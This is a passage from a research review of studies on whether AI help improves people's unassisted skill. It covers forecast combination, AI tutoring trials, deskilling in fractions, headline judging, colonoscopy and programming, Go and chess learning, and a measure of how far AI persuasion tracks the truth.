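M is negative if Dana tends to forecast lower than the AI when the AI is too high, and higher when it is too low. Here M is −0.048 and A is 0.106, so the best λ is about 0.45 and the reduction is about 0.022. If her disagreements were unrelated to the AI's mistakes, M would be zero and it would be best to ignore her.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether adding AI forecasts could improve a stronger source, which was a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. Across 4,974 resolved questions, the best AI model's Brier score was 25% worse than the stronger source's, but adding the AI forecasts still improved that source's score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The AI forecasts helped less where more people had traded or forecast, possibly because larger crowds had already used the same information.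 On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but too uncertain to rule out zero.

The formula works the same way when a person is the weaker source, but it requires a track record. Tiwari and colleagues did not combine forecasts until at least 150 earlier questions had been resolved. Someone who makes a few forecasts a month would take years to reach 150, though an organisation could pool the records of many people.

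Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider what someone can do without such a record. In their model, a person knows how good their own forecasts are but not how accurate the AI is. The person can still find a rule for using the AI that is sure to help if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as their own. If the errors do tend to go together, a guarantee requires

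γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

where γ is the most that the two sets of errors could plausibly vary together, and δ is the least that the AI's forecasts could plausibly vary with the truth. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI must be or the worse the person must be. At some point the person is mostly just replacing their own forecast with the AI's.

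In a comparison of forecasts from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, the errors correlated at 0.963, which would leave almost no room for a guaranteed improvement. Asking the models to take a contrarian view reduced the correlation to 0.498, but the combined forecast hardly improved.

The 0.963 correlation calls for caution. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%, so something may be wrong with the data. Errors on yes-or-no questions also tend to correlate even when people reason differently. If two people both say 50% and the event happens, for example, both are 50 points too low. Combining forecasts can still help when errors are highly correlated. In the example above, averaging Dana's forecasts with the AI's helps, although their errors correlate at 0.875. But a high correlation makes it harder to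 know whether combining forecasts will help without checking past results.

### Why the order matters

If Dana sees the AI's forecast before making her own, she may abandon her doubts and answer 80% every time. Her Brier score would then improve from 0.170 to 0.160, so the AI seems to have helped her. But averaging her forecasts with the AI's would now give a score of 0.160, instead of the 0.139 from averaging in her original forecasts, because her new forecasts no longer include her doubts about four of the events.

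If she had moved every forecast the same fraction of the way towards 80%, we could recover that information by giving more weight to her remaining disagreements with the AI. This is impossible once she agrees with the AI completely, because there are no disagreements left to weight.

Tiwari and colleagues found a partial version of this effect in AI models. When the models saw the market's or crowd's forecast first, their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the most they could add to a combined forecast fell by 53%, and their average disagreement with the market or crowd fell from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The researchers can't be sure that imitation caused the whole loss.

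They did not test people, but in Shi and colleagues' study, raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions similarly had less to add to its answers than raters who had not. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) discusses the risk that many forecasters who consult the same AI could also share its errors.

It therefore makes sense to record people's forecasts before showing them the AI's, and to use those first forecasts in the combined one. People can still revise afterwards, and comparing both versions with the outcome would show whether the revisions helped.

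### A better forecast or a better forecaster

Forecasts can improve without Dana becoming a better forecaster. The combined forecast in the example is better than either source, but she is just as pessimistic as before. Even if she copies the AI and her score improves, she may have learned nothing that would help her forecast the next ten events.

Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Ming measured AI's lasting effect on people's forecasting, which would show whether it makes them better forecasters. The studies that combined forecasts used existing ones from people and markets. Forecasting is also a slow way to learn, since people may wait months to find out whether they were right.

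The two goals can even conflict. Dana might improve her unassisted accuracy by studying the AI's methods until she forecasts as well as it does. But if she also starts to miss the same things it misses, her forecasts will add less when someone combines them with the AI's.

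## Do students taught by AI know more when tested alone?

Students need to learn from an AI that teaches them, because lessons are meant to improve what they know afterward, whereas a forecaster who can always consult an AI may not need to learn anything from it. Schools also routinely test students without help, so there is far more evidence on unassisted accuracy in education than in forecasting or fact-checking.

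### The Turkish school trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 maths students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

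The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only its textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the teachers' solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full answer.

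| Practised with | Average mark in practice | Average mark in the exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% relative to the control group but lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but had no detectable effect on exam marks. The exam was an easy test of learning because it came straight after practice and every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

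Both chatbots used GPT-4, so the damage came from how GPT Base was set up, not from the model. But GPT Tutor was both given the correct solutions and told not to reveal them. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers, so it may simply have taught students the wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. The chatbot's logical errors clearly lowered practice marks, but there was no clear sign that they lowered marks on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was a request for the answer. Copying is therefore a more likely explanation for their lower exam marks than the chatbot's errors, though a third chatbot that freely gave correct answers would have been a better test.

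Why GPT Tutor didn't help is less clear. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers. But students with GPT Tutor sent more messages than those with GPT Base, and spent 13% more time using it. Perhaps GPT Tutor was about as good as a textbook for practising something the teacher had just explained.

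### Three trials that found gains

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a custom chatbot with a Harvard physics class in which students solved problems together and an instructor gave feedback. The 194 students each took one lesson in each format, in an order that depended on their group. They learned significantly more with the chatbot, and in less time. Miller and Kestin have since described the learning gains as approaching a standard deviation.

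Extra time can't explain that result, and neither can human supervision, because the comparison group had the instructor. The chatbot did benefit from a teacher's preparation. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave it the same activities and feedback notes that he used in class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. GPT Tutor had similar advantages, but it helped students review material they had already been taught, whereas the Harvard chatbot introduced new ideas. Students may gain more from a tutor when the material is new. The gains were immediate, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, so they don't show what students remembered a month later.

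Human supervision is a bigger problem in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools used Eedi, an online maths platform. When they got a question wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching, which drafted messages for a human to check.

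The best measure of learning was the first question of the next unit, which students answered before getting any help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4). The 10-point lead over hints is much more certain, but a chat probably takes longer than reading a hint, and a qualified teacher was always involved.

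The teachers sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most a character or two changed, so LearnLM did most of the tutoring. Many of the teachers' larger edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. Without those edits, more students might have given up. Because the same students switched between LearnLM and human tutors, the trial can't show the cumulative effect of either.

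*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a World Bank programme in Nigeria in which secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot. Contractor and Reyes, who reviewed this and other trials, report that among 759 students the programme raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations on an unassisted English test and by 0.21 on the school's regular end-of-term exam, compared with a group that had no AI. The exam gain is good evidence that students learned more than how to do well on the researchers' own test. But the programme consisted of teacher-guided after-school classes, so the gains could come from the extra English or the teachers' attention. Isolating Copilot's contribution would have required a control group that took the same classes without it.

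### What a direct answer takes away

In one practice problem in the Turkish trial, students had to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Suppose a student tries it without help.

The student first has to remember that parallel lines have the same slope. Recalling a fact makes it easier to recall again, often more than rereading it does. Psychologists call this *retrieval practice*.

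Next she has to find the slope of the original line, and she may be stuck for a while. This can be *productive struggle*, because trying and failing shows her what she doesn't know, so she gets more from an explanation afterwards. The struggle stops being productive if help comes so late that she gives up.

Suppose she decides the slope is 2 because 2 is the number in front of x. Good *feedback on errors* would tell her that this works only when the equation has the form y = mx + c. She then rearranges the equation and gets a slope of 2/3, which leads to the answer 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. She has corrected a rule she would otherwise have applied to the next line too.

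If a chatbot just tells her that the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, she gets full marks without doing any of this. She doesn't need to recall anything, and she never makes the mistake about slopes, so nobody corrects it. The exam is then the first time she has to work out a slope on her own.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly varied how people used the same AI, for example by making it withhold answers or telling people to take notes. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, the more active group did better on later unassisted tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In their own study at Middlebury College, students who had GPT-4o write for them handed in much better essays than the control group (by 1.50 standard deviations). A week later, writing without AI, they did no better than the control group. That comparison is weak, because students chose how to use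 the AI and only about six used it purely to do the writing.

However, withholding help doesn't always work. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave university students in Berlin a GPT-4 tutor for two economics texts. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unassisted exam than students who had only the texts. Those who had to read for ten minutes before using it scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. If students need an explanation to make sense of a text, ten minutes without one may just waste their time.

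The clearest evidence on feedback comes from Oreopoulos and colleagues, who studied more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee in March 2026 as they practised maths on a platform called NUMI. After a mistake, half the students saw a worked solution, while the other half had an AI tutor that could guide them through the problem step by step. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, the tutor raised the chance of a correct next attempt after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. It also added 2.9 minutes to the time they took to reach a right answer. These figures include only students who made mistakes, and the tutor affected who made them, so the groups are not perfectly comparable.

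### Why not ask students whether they learned?

In Turkey, students who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than the control group but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it.

Students can also fail to notice that they have learned more. At Middlebury, students with access to AI did better than the control group on the test immediately after studying, but they rated their own knowledge no higher.

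One likely reason is that people judge their learning by how smoothly the work went, and a chatbot makes it go smoothly whether or not they are doing the thinking. A clear explanation also feels familiar the second time, and students can easily mistake that familiarity for being able to produce the explanation themselves. They also can't see how they would have done otherwise. On the Middlebury test a week later, students who had worked without AI guessed that AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, while the true effect was about 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed on average that it had raised their own scores by 3.0 points and other people's by 11.2.

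### The very large averages

Some meta-analyses suggest that chatbots greatly improve learning. Deng and colleagues found an average effect of 0.7, more than twice the 0.29 that Contractor and Reyes cite for human tutoring programmes. But only a minority of the studies in Deng and colleagues' average clearly kept ChatGPT out of the final assessment.

In a meta-analysis, the Turkish trial's effects would be about 1.26 standard deviations for GPT Tutor and 0.48 for GPT Base if calculated from the practice marks, but −0.01 and −0.19 if calculated from the exam marks. Similarly, when Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught programming to 69 children and teenagers, OpenAI's Codex raised performance during training by 1.67 standard deviations but made no detectable difference on a test taken without it immediately afterwards.

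Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments that compared AI with no AI and tested everyone unassisted. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so a randomly chosen student from the AI group would outscore one from the control group about 55% of the time. This average may be too high, because some small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. The four largest trials found effects between −0.19 and 0.26, while the largest estimate, 0.86, came from a study of 95 undergraduates.

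The problem may affect other reviews. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in maths teaching, cites a reanalysis that, after adjusting for publication bias, found no evidence that ChatGPT improves learning. *LLAMA LIMA* itself concludes only that AI "may support" learning in maths, particularly as part of regular teaching.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another 2026 meta-analysis, found that effects did not differ significantly by type of assessment, length of study or version of the model. This doesn't address the criticism unless the types of assessment separate tests taken with AI from tests taken without it, since students can take a multiple-choice test or write an essay either way.

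### The trials of 2026

Newer trials have run longer or tested students after a delay. In Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team (2026) randomly assigned 48 maths classes either to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,423 students analysed, who took the final test unassisted. The AI was part of existing lessons, so extra teaching time is unlikely to explain the gain.

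*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) studied Medly in English schools. Medly is an AI tutor that sets exam-style science questions and marks the answers. For four weeks, students spent about 30 minutes a week either using Medly or revising the same topic however they liked. On the final test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the control group averaged 11.39 (g = 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

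Only 644 of the 929 students took the final test, and more dropped out of the control group (33.2%) than the Medly group (27.7%). If the weakest students left, the trial understates Medly's benefit, but if keen students left because they couldn't have Medly, it overstates it. The control group could use other revision websites, so Medly seems to have helped more than ordinary revision. Some of its advantage may just be practice at writing the kind of answer examiners want.

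The Tennessee trial had a stricter comparison, because the control group used the same platform with the AI tutor turned off. It also tested students a week later. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right, 40.2% of the AI group and 37.0% of the control group correctly answered a question like those in their first practice exercise (p = 0.065). On a topic they had not practised, the two groups did about equally well. Among students who could move on whenever they liked, the tutor made almost no difference to results on the later test.

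Oreopoulos and colleagues think the three-in-a-row rule gave students a reason to use the tutor properly, since a copied answer wouldn't help with the next question. That is plausible, but the 3-point gain is the most favourable of several results and is based on a single question. Without AI, the rule made students 28.7 points more likely to get three in a row right but didn't improve their scores a week later.

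Other experiments published in 2026 found no gain. The table shows them alongside the trials above, with effects in standard deviations unless marked otherwise.

| Trial | Compared with | When students were tested | Effect on unassisted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, maths with Gemini | Ordinary lessons | End of eight weeks | 0.26 |
| England, science with Medly | Students' own revision | End of four weeks | 0.33 |
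| Tennessee, maths with NUMI's AI tutor | NUMI without AI | One week after one session | 3 percentage points (p = 0.065) |
| Middlebury, new topics with GPT-4o | Web without AI | One week after one session | 0.21 (p = 0.068) |
| Munich, programming with ChatGPT or a tutor that gave guidance | No AI | After a 90-minute exercise | −0.01 and −0.07 |
| Nottingham, Esperanto with ChatGPT, with or without advice on using it | Web without AI | After one session | −0.12 and 0.04 |

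Students gained the most in the two programmes that lasted for weeks and built AI into set lessons or activities. Those programmes also had the least controlled comparisons, so it is too early to conclude that their length caused the larger gains.

The only evidence here that covers years is observational, and it suggests instead that students who use AI know less when tested alone. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as they began using AI at different times. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished homework 30% faster, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The students mostly used general chatbots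 such as Doubao and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*.

The researchers estimated these effects by comparing how scores changed among students who had started using AI with how they changed among those who had not. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but not of other changes that happened when students started using AI. For example, a student who loses interest in school may start copying homework from a chatbot and also stop revising, and the method would attribute the effect of both on the student's scores to the chatbot.

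Still, some details suggest that copying did harm. Contractor and Reyes report that the losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as non-users did just as well in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the study of a commercial learning platform, found that students did worse on supervised word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, after ChatGPT's release, but FutureEd's *From the Field* reports no decline on graphing problems.

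The Chinese results are compatible with the gains in Sierra Leone and England, where students used teaching tools in planned sessions rather than general chatbots on unsupervised homework. But trials of four or eight weeks can't rule out a loss that takes two years to emerge. None of the trials in the table tested students more than about a week after they last used the AI. The experimental evidence so far that gains last even that long comes mainly from Tennessee and Middlebury, where each difference was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

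## Do people judge better after the AI is taken away?

Unlike students, who expect a test at the end of a lesson, adults who ask an AI for help are usually just trying to get something done, and nobody tests them on it afterwards. They may still need the skill later if the AI is down, if the rules forbid using it, or if they have to notice its mistakes.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 US adults from an online research platform. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The third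 experiment followed the same plan with reading-comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

| | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Second fraction experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
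| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In all three, the AI group did better than the control group while it had GPT-5 and worse once it didn't.

For fractions, the second experiment gives the more trustworthy estimate because it used a pre-test to decide whom to exclude. The first lost many more weak participants from the control group than from the AI group, which made the AI look more harmful. The gap between the groups was 16 points in the first experiment and six in the second (p = 0.020).

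Giving up explains only part of the gap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved 79% of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved 83% of theirs. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance in that experiment, but it was clearer in the other two.

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who didn't use GPT-5 solved 89%. The harm seems to have fallen on the people who asked for answers, but people chose how to use GPT-5, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

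The non-users' scores are a good reason for caution. They beat the control group by 12 points, but they can't have learned fractions from a sidebar they didn't use. They were probably more able or more motivated than average, which three easy pre-test problems didn't detect. The people who asked for answers may have differed in the opposite direction. If GPT-5 harmed only them, their scores would have had to fall by about 10 points on average to lower the whole group's average by six. That is slightly less than the 12 points by which they trailed the control group.

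The researchers suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. A simpler possibility is that the control group was warmed up from doing 11 problems by hand. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The researchers also tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so we don't know whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

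### A month of checking headlines

Rani and colleagues ran their study of news headlines for four weeks, which gave skills more time to grow or fade. In the 2026 revision, they analysed the 67 of 105 recruits who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. Talking to GPT-4o raised participants' accuracy on the headlines they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they then judged new headlines alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < 0.001).

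Nearly all of that decline came from fabricated headlines, while accuracy on genuine ones barely changed. Participants seem to have become worse at spotting fakes, at least by the end of a session. If they had simply become more trusting, they would have accepted more of the genuine headlines too.

It is much less clear whether the chatbot caused this, because the study had no control group. The study also measured unassisted accuracy a second way, using headlines that people judged at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot. On those headlines, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and the difference could be chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to 1.7).

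Fatigue could explain why the decline was steeper at the end of the session. The new headlines came last in a 40-minute sitting, after conversations of up to nine exchanges on each of four items. The same fatigue at every visit would have lowered the final scores in week 0 too, so it must have grown worse by the third visit if it explains the decline. That is quite possible, since participants earned $8 a session regardless of performance and the novelty had presumably worn off. Someone who has stopped looking closely will also miss the flaws in a fake picture but still accept a real one, which is the pattern Rani and colleagues found. They think short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the drop, but the study can't separate the two effects.

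The scores from the start of each session do support the more modest conclusion that, unless the later headlines were harder, a month of conversations with the chatbot didn't make people noticeably better at judging headlines by themselves.

The style of conversation may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation but better afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). That would fit the better results from tutors that make students do some of the work. But Rani and colleagues classified the conversations by 21 strategies, and with that many comparisons, we would expect a result like this by chance.

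*Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In it, 31 people rated the credibility of nine real social media posts about climate change, each combining a map from a credible institution with a misleading headline. They rated three posts alone, then three with advice from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then three more alone. On a scale from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible), the average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with the advice, and was still −1.98 after the advice stopped. The difference between the first and last phases was statistically significant.

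However, every post was misleading, so becoming suspicious of everything would look the same as learning to spot errors. The study also had no control group, and repeatedly rating posts for credibility may make people more careful. Liu and colleagues mention this possibility and decline to describe the extra scepticism as better calibration.

The participants' written reasons are more encouraging. In the last phase, people cited evidence more often than at the start and relied less on what they already knew. They may have learned to check a headline against its map. Testing them on some accurate posts would have shown whether this improved their judgment or only made them more suspicious of posts in general.

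The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rani and colleagues found a decline over repeated sessions, but the climate study had no later sessions, so a decline could not have shown up there. The climate posts also all had the same fault, so advice about one applied directly to the next. In the headline study, the chatbot based its argument partly on a web search about the specific event, which wouldn't help anyone judge a different picture.

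### Learning and losing skills at work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library for running several operations at once that was new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone worked as fast as they could for up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

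The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74, p = 0.010). The difference in average speed between the groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask the AI.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had practised this skill. People also need it to check code written by an AI.

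Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or repair their code, and they averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12 asked about concepts or asked it to explain the code it wrote, and they averaged about 69%. As in the fraction experiments, people chose their own approach, and curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more with any tool. Some approaches were also used by very few people. The highest average score, 86%, came from only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it.

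These programmers failed to learn a skill, but none lost a skill they already had. The evidence that experienced people can lose one comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

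The study was an observational comparison of two periods, so different patients, the time of year or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. The researchers could adjust only for factors they measured. The finding is still more worrying than a low score on a quiz, because it concerns doctors who already had the skill and were working with real patients.

A later, longer study did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

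| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced doctors still seemed to do better than at the start, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of that group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

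The confidence intervals allow a rough comparison with Poland, though the two studies counted different things. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI ran from 24% lower to 12% higher than before it. For the less experienced, it ran from 21% lower to 34% higher. Both intervals exclude the 31% loss found in Poland, but a 15% loss would be compatible with all the results.

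Timing may also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors get used to working without AI again. If so, doctors' unassisted work might suffer more in a hospital where AI is sometimes unavailable than in one that gives it up.

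The Norwegian study also lacked a control group. The less experienced doctors' first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage might well improve in that time without AI. An unchanged result could therefore mean that they ended up less skilled than they would have been without it. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection held steady after an AI system was introduced.

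### Go and chess players who got better

Professional Go players have had superhuman AI in their field for longer than almost anyone. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a former world champion, and by the end of 2017 players had other superhuman programs to study. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move.

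The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. After the programs appeared, an ordinary move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less than before. The first move in a game that departed from all earlier games improved even more. Before 2016, such moves lowered the chance of winning by about 0.6 points more than other moves did, and afterwards by only about 0.1 points more.

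Players might have improved by memorising the moves that the programs recommended, which would be closer to a corrected belief than to a skill. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's top recommendation, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though nearly every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line. Memorisation can't explain all of these results, so the players had probably learned something that transferred to new positions.

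The study had no control group, because superhuman programs became available to the whole profession at about the same time. Something else could have improved Go in those years, but it would have had to begin just as these programs appeared, after decades of little change. The analysis also treats KataGo's evaluations as correct. That is reasonable because KataGo plays far better than people, but it may overrate the moves of players who have adopted the style of such programs.

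DeepMind researchers have tried to teach people concepts learned by an AI more directly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles alone. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

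The study had four players and no control group, so we can't rule out that they just got used to this kind of puzzle. The "correct" answer was also whatever AlphaZero would play, so the test measured how well they had learned to predict AlphaZero's moves. But the grandmasters had to apply an idea to positions they hadn't seen, and they were already among the best players in the world, so they can't have had many easy ways left to improve.

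Training with chess computers has helped ordinary players too. A 2023 study by Gaessler and Piezunka, cited in Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), found that it raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

### What the players had

The Go results differ from those of the fraction experiments partly because the comparison groups were different. In the fraction experiments, people who lost access to GPT-5 did worse than others who had practised alone, whereas Shin and colleagues could only compare Go players with earlier play. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since participants in the headline study didn't improve on their own earlier scores either.

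A more important difference is when people used the AI. Go and chess players study with a program between games and then must play without it, so a player who let the program do all the thinking would gain nothing. In the fraction and programming experiments, people had the AI during the task itself, and it could do the task for them.

Players also get feedback on their own ideas. They can try a move, see how the program rates it, and later find out whether it works against an opponent. In the fraction experiments, everyone also saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, but people who copied from GPT-5 made few mistakes of their own to learn from.

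The studies also differ in their participants' motivation and time. Professional players have years to study, and their careers depend on playing well. Participants in the second fraction experiment received $3.40 for about 15 minutes, regardless of their score.

Initial skill is a less convincing explanation. Grandmasters and Go professionals are experts, but so were the Polish doctors, and weaker chess players gained the most from computers. Yao also mentions a call centre, studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), where an AI assistant helped novices the most. When the assistant went down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it.

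These explanations are hard to test outside the laboratory. Fan points out that experiments can measure whether people are acquiring skills, but not on the scale at which they now use AI, and that large-scale records of AI use don't show what anyone is learning. Competitive programming is a partial exception because its practice sites keep detailed histories and its top contests ban AI.

Yao followed 10,419 users of one such site, Codeforces, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for a pattern AI use might leave, with more problems solved on the first attempt and less trial and error. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points on average, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests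 that ban AI, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Yao suggests that people who reach those contests use AI to support their practice, while many others use it instead of practicing. The ban might encourage better habits, or the qualifying rounds might filter out people with bad ones, and we can't tell which from his data. The pattern is also an indirect sign of AI use, and Codeforces doesn't supervise its own contests, so some of the ratings may reflect help from AI.

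A three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers comes closer to a direct test. As Yao describes it, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved the documents the lawyers drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than the control group, but more of them scored well and more scored badly. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some junior lawyers and replacing it for others. To find out why the effect differed, researchers would have to randomly assign how the lawyers use the AI as well as whether they have it, as some have done with students.

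## How can better understanding be told apart from persuasion?

The chatbot in the month-long headline study was nearly always right, so even people who simply deferred to it became more accurate. Every study in which an AI argues only for true claims has this weakness. Researchers can address it by randomly assigning the AI to argue for or against a claim, then comparing how far people's beliefs move toward the AI's position. If people respond to the truth, or to something that usually comes with it, such as better evidence, their beliefs should move further when the AI is right, whereas if a fluent argument is enough, they should move about as far when it is wrong.

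### Calculating the truth advantage

The *truth advantage* is the extent to which an AI moves people further when it argues for true claims than for false ones:

truth advantage = T − F

T is how many points people move, on average, towards the AI's position when that position is true, and F is how many they move towards it when it is false. If the AI is right in a share r of its conversations, then

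average movement towards the truth = rT − (1 − r)F

Suppose two chatbots talk to people who are unsure about a set of claims.

| | T | F | Truth advantage | Movement towards the truth if right 80% of the time | If right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 15 | 5 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Second chatbot | 15 | 15 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

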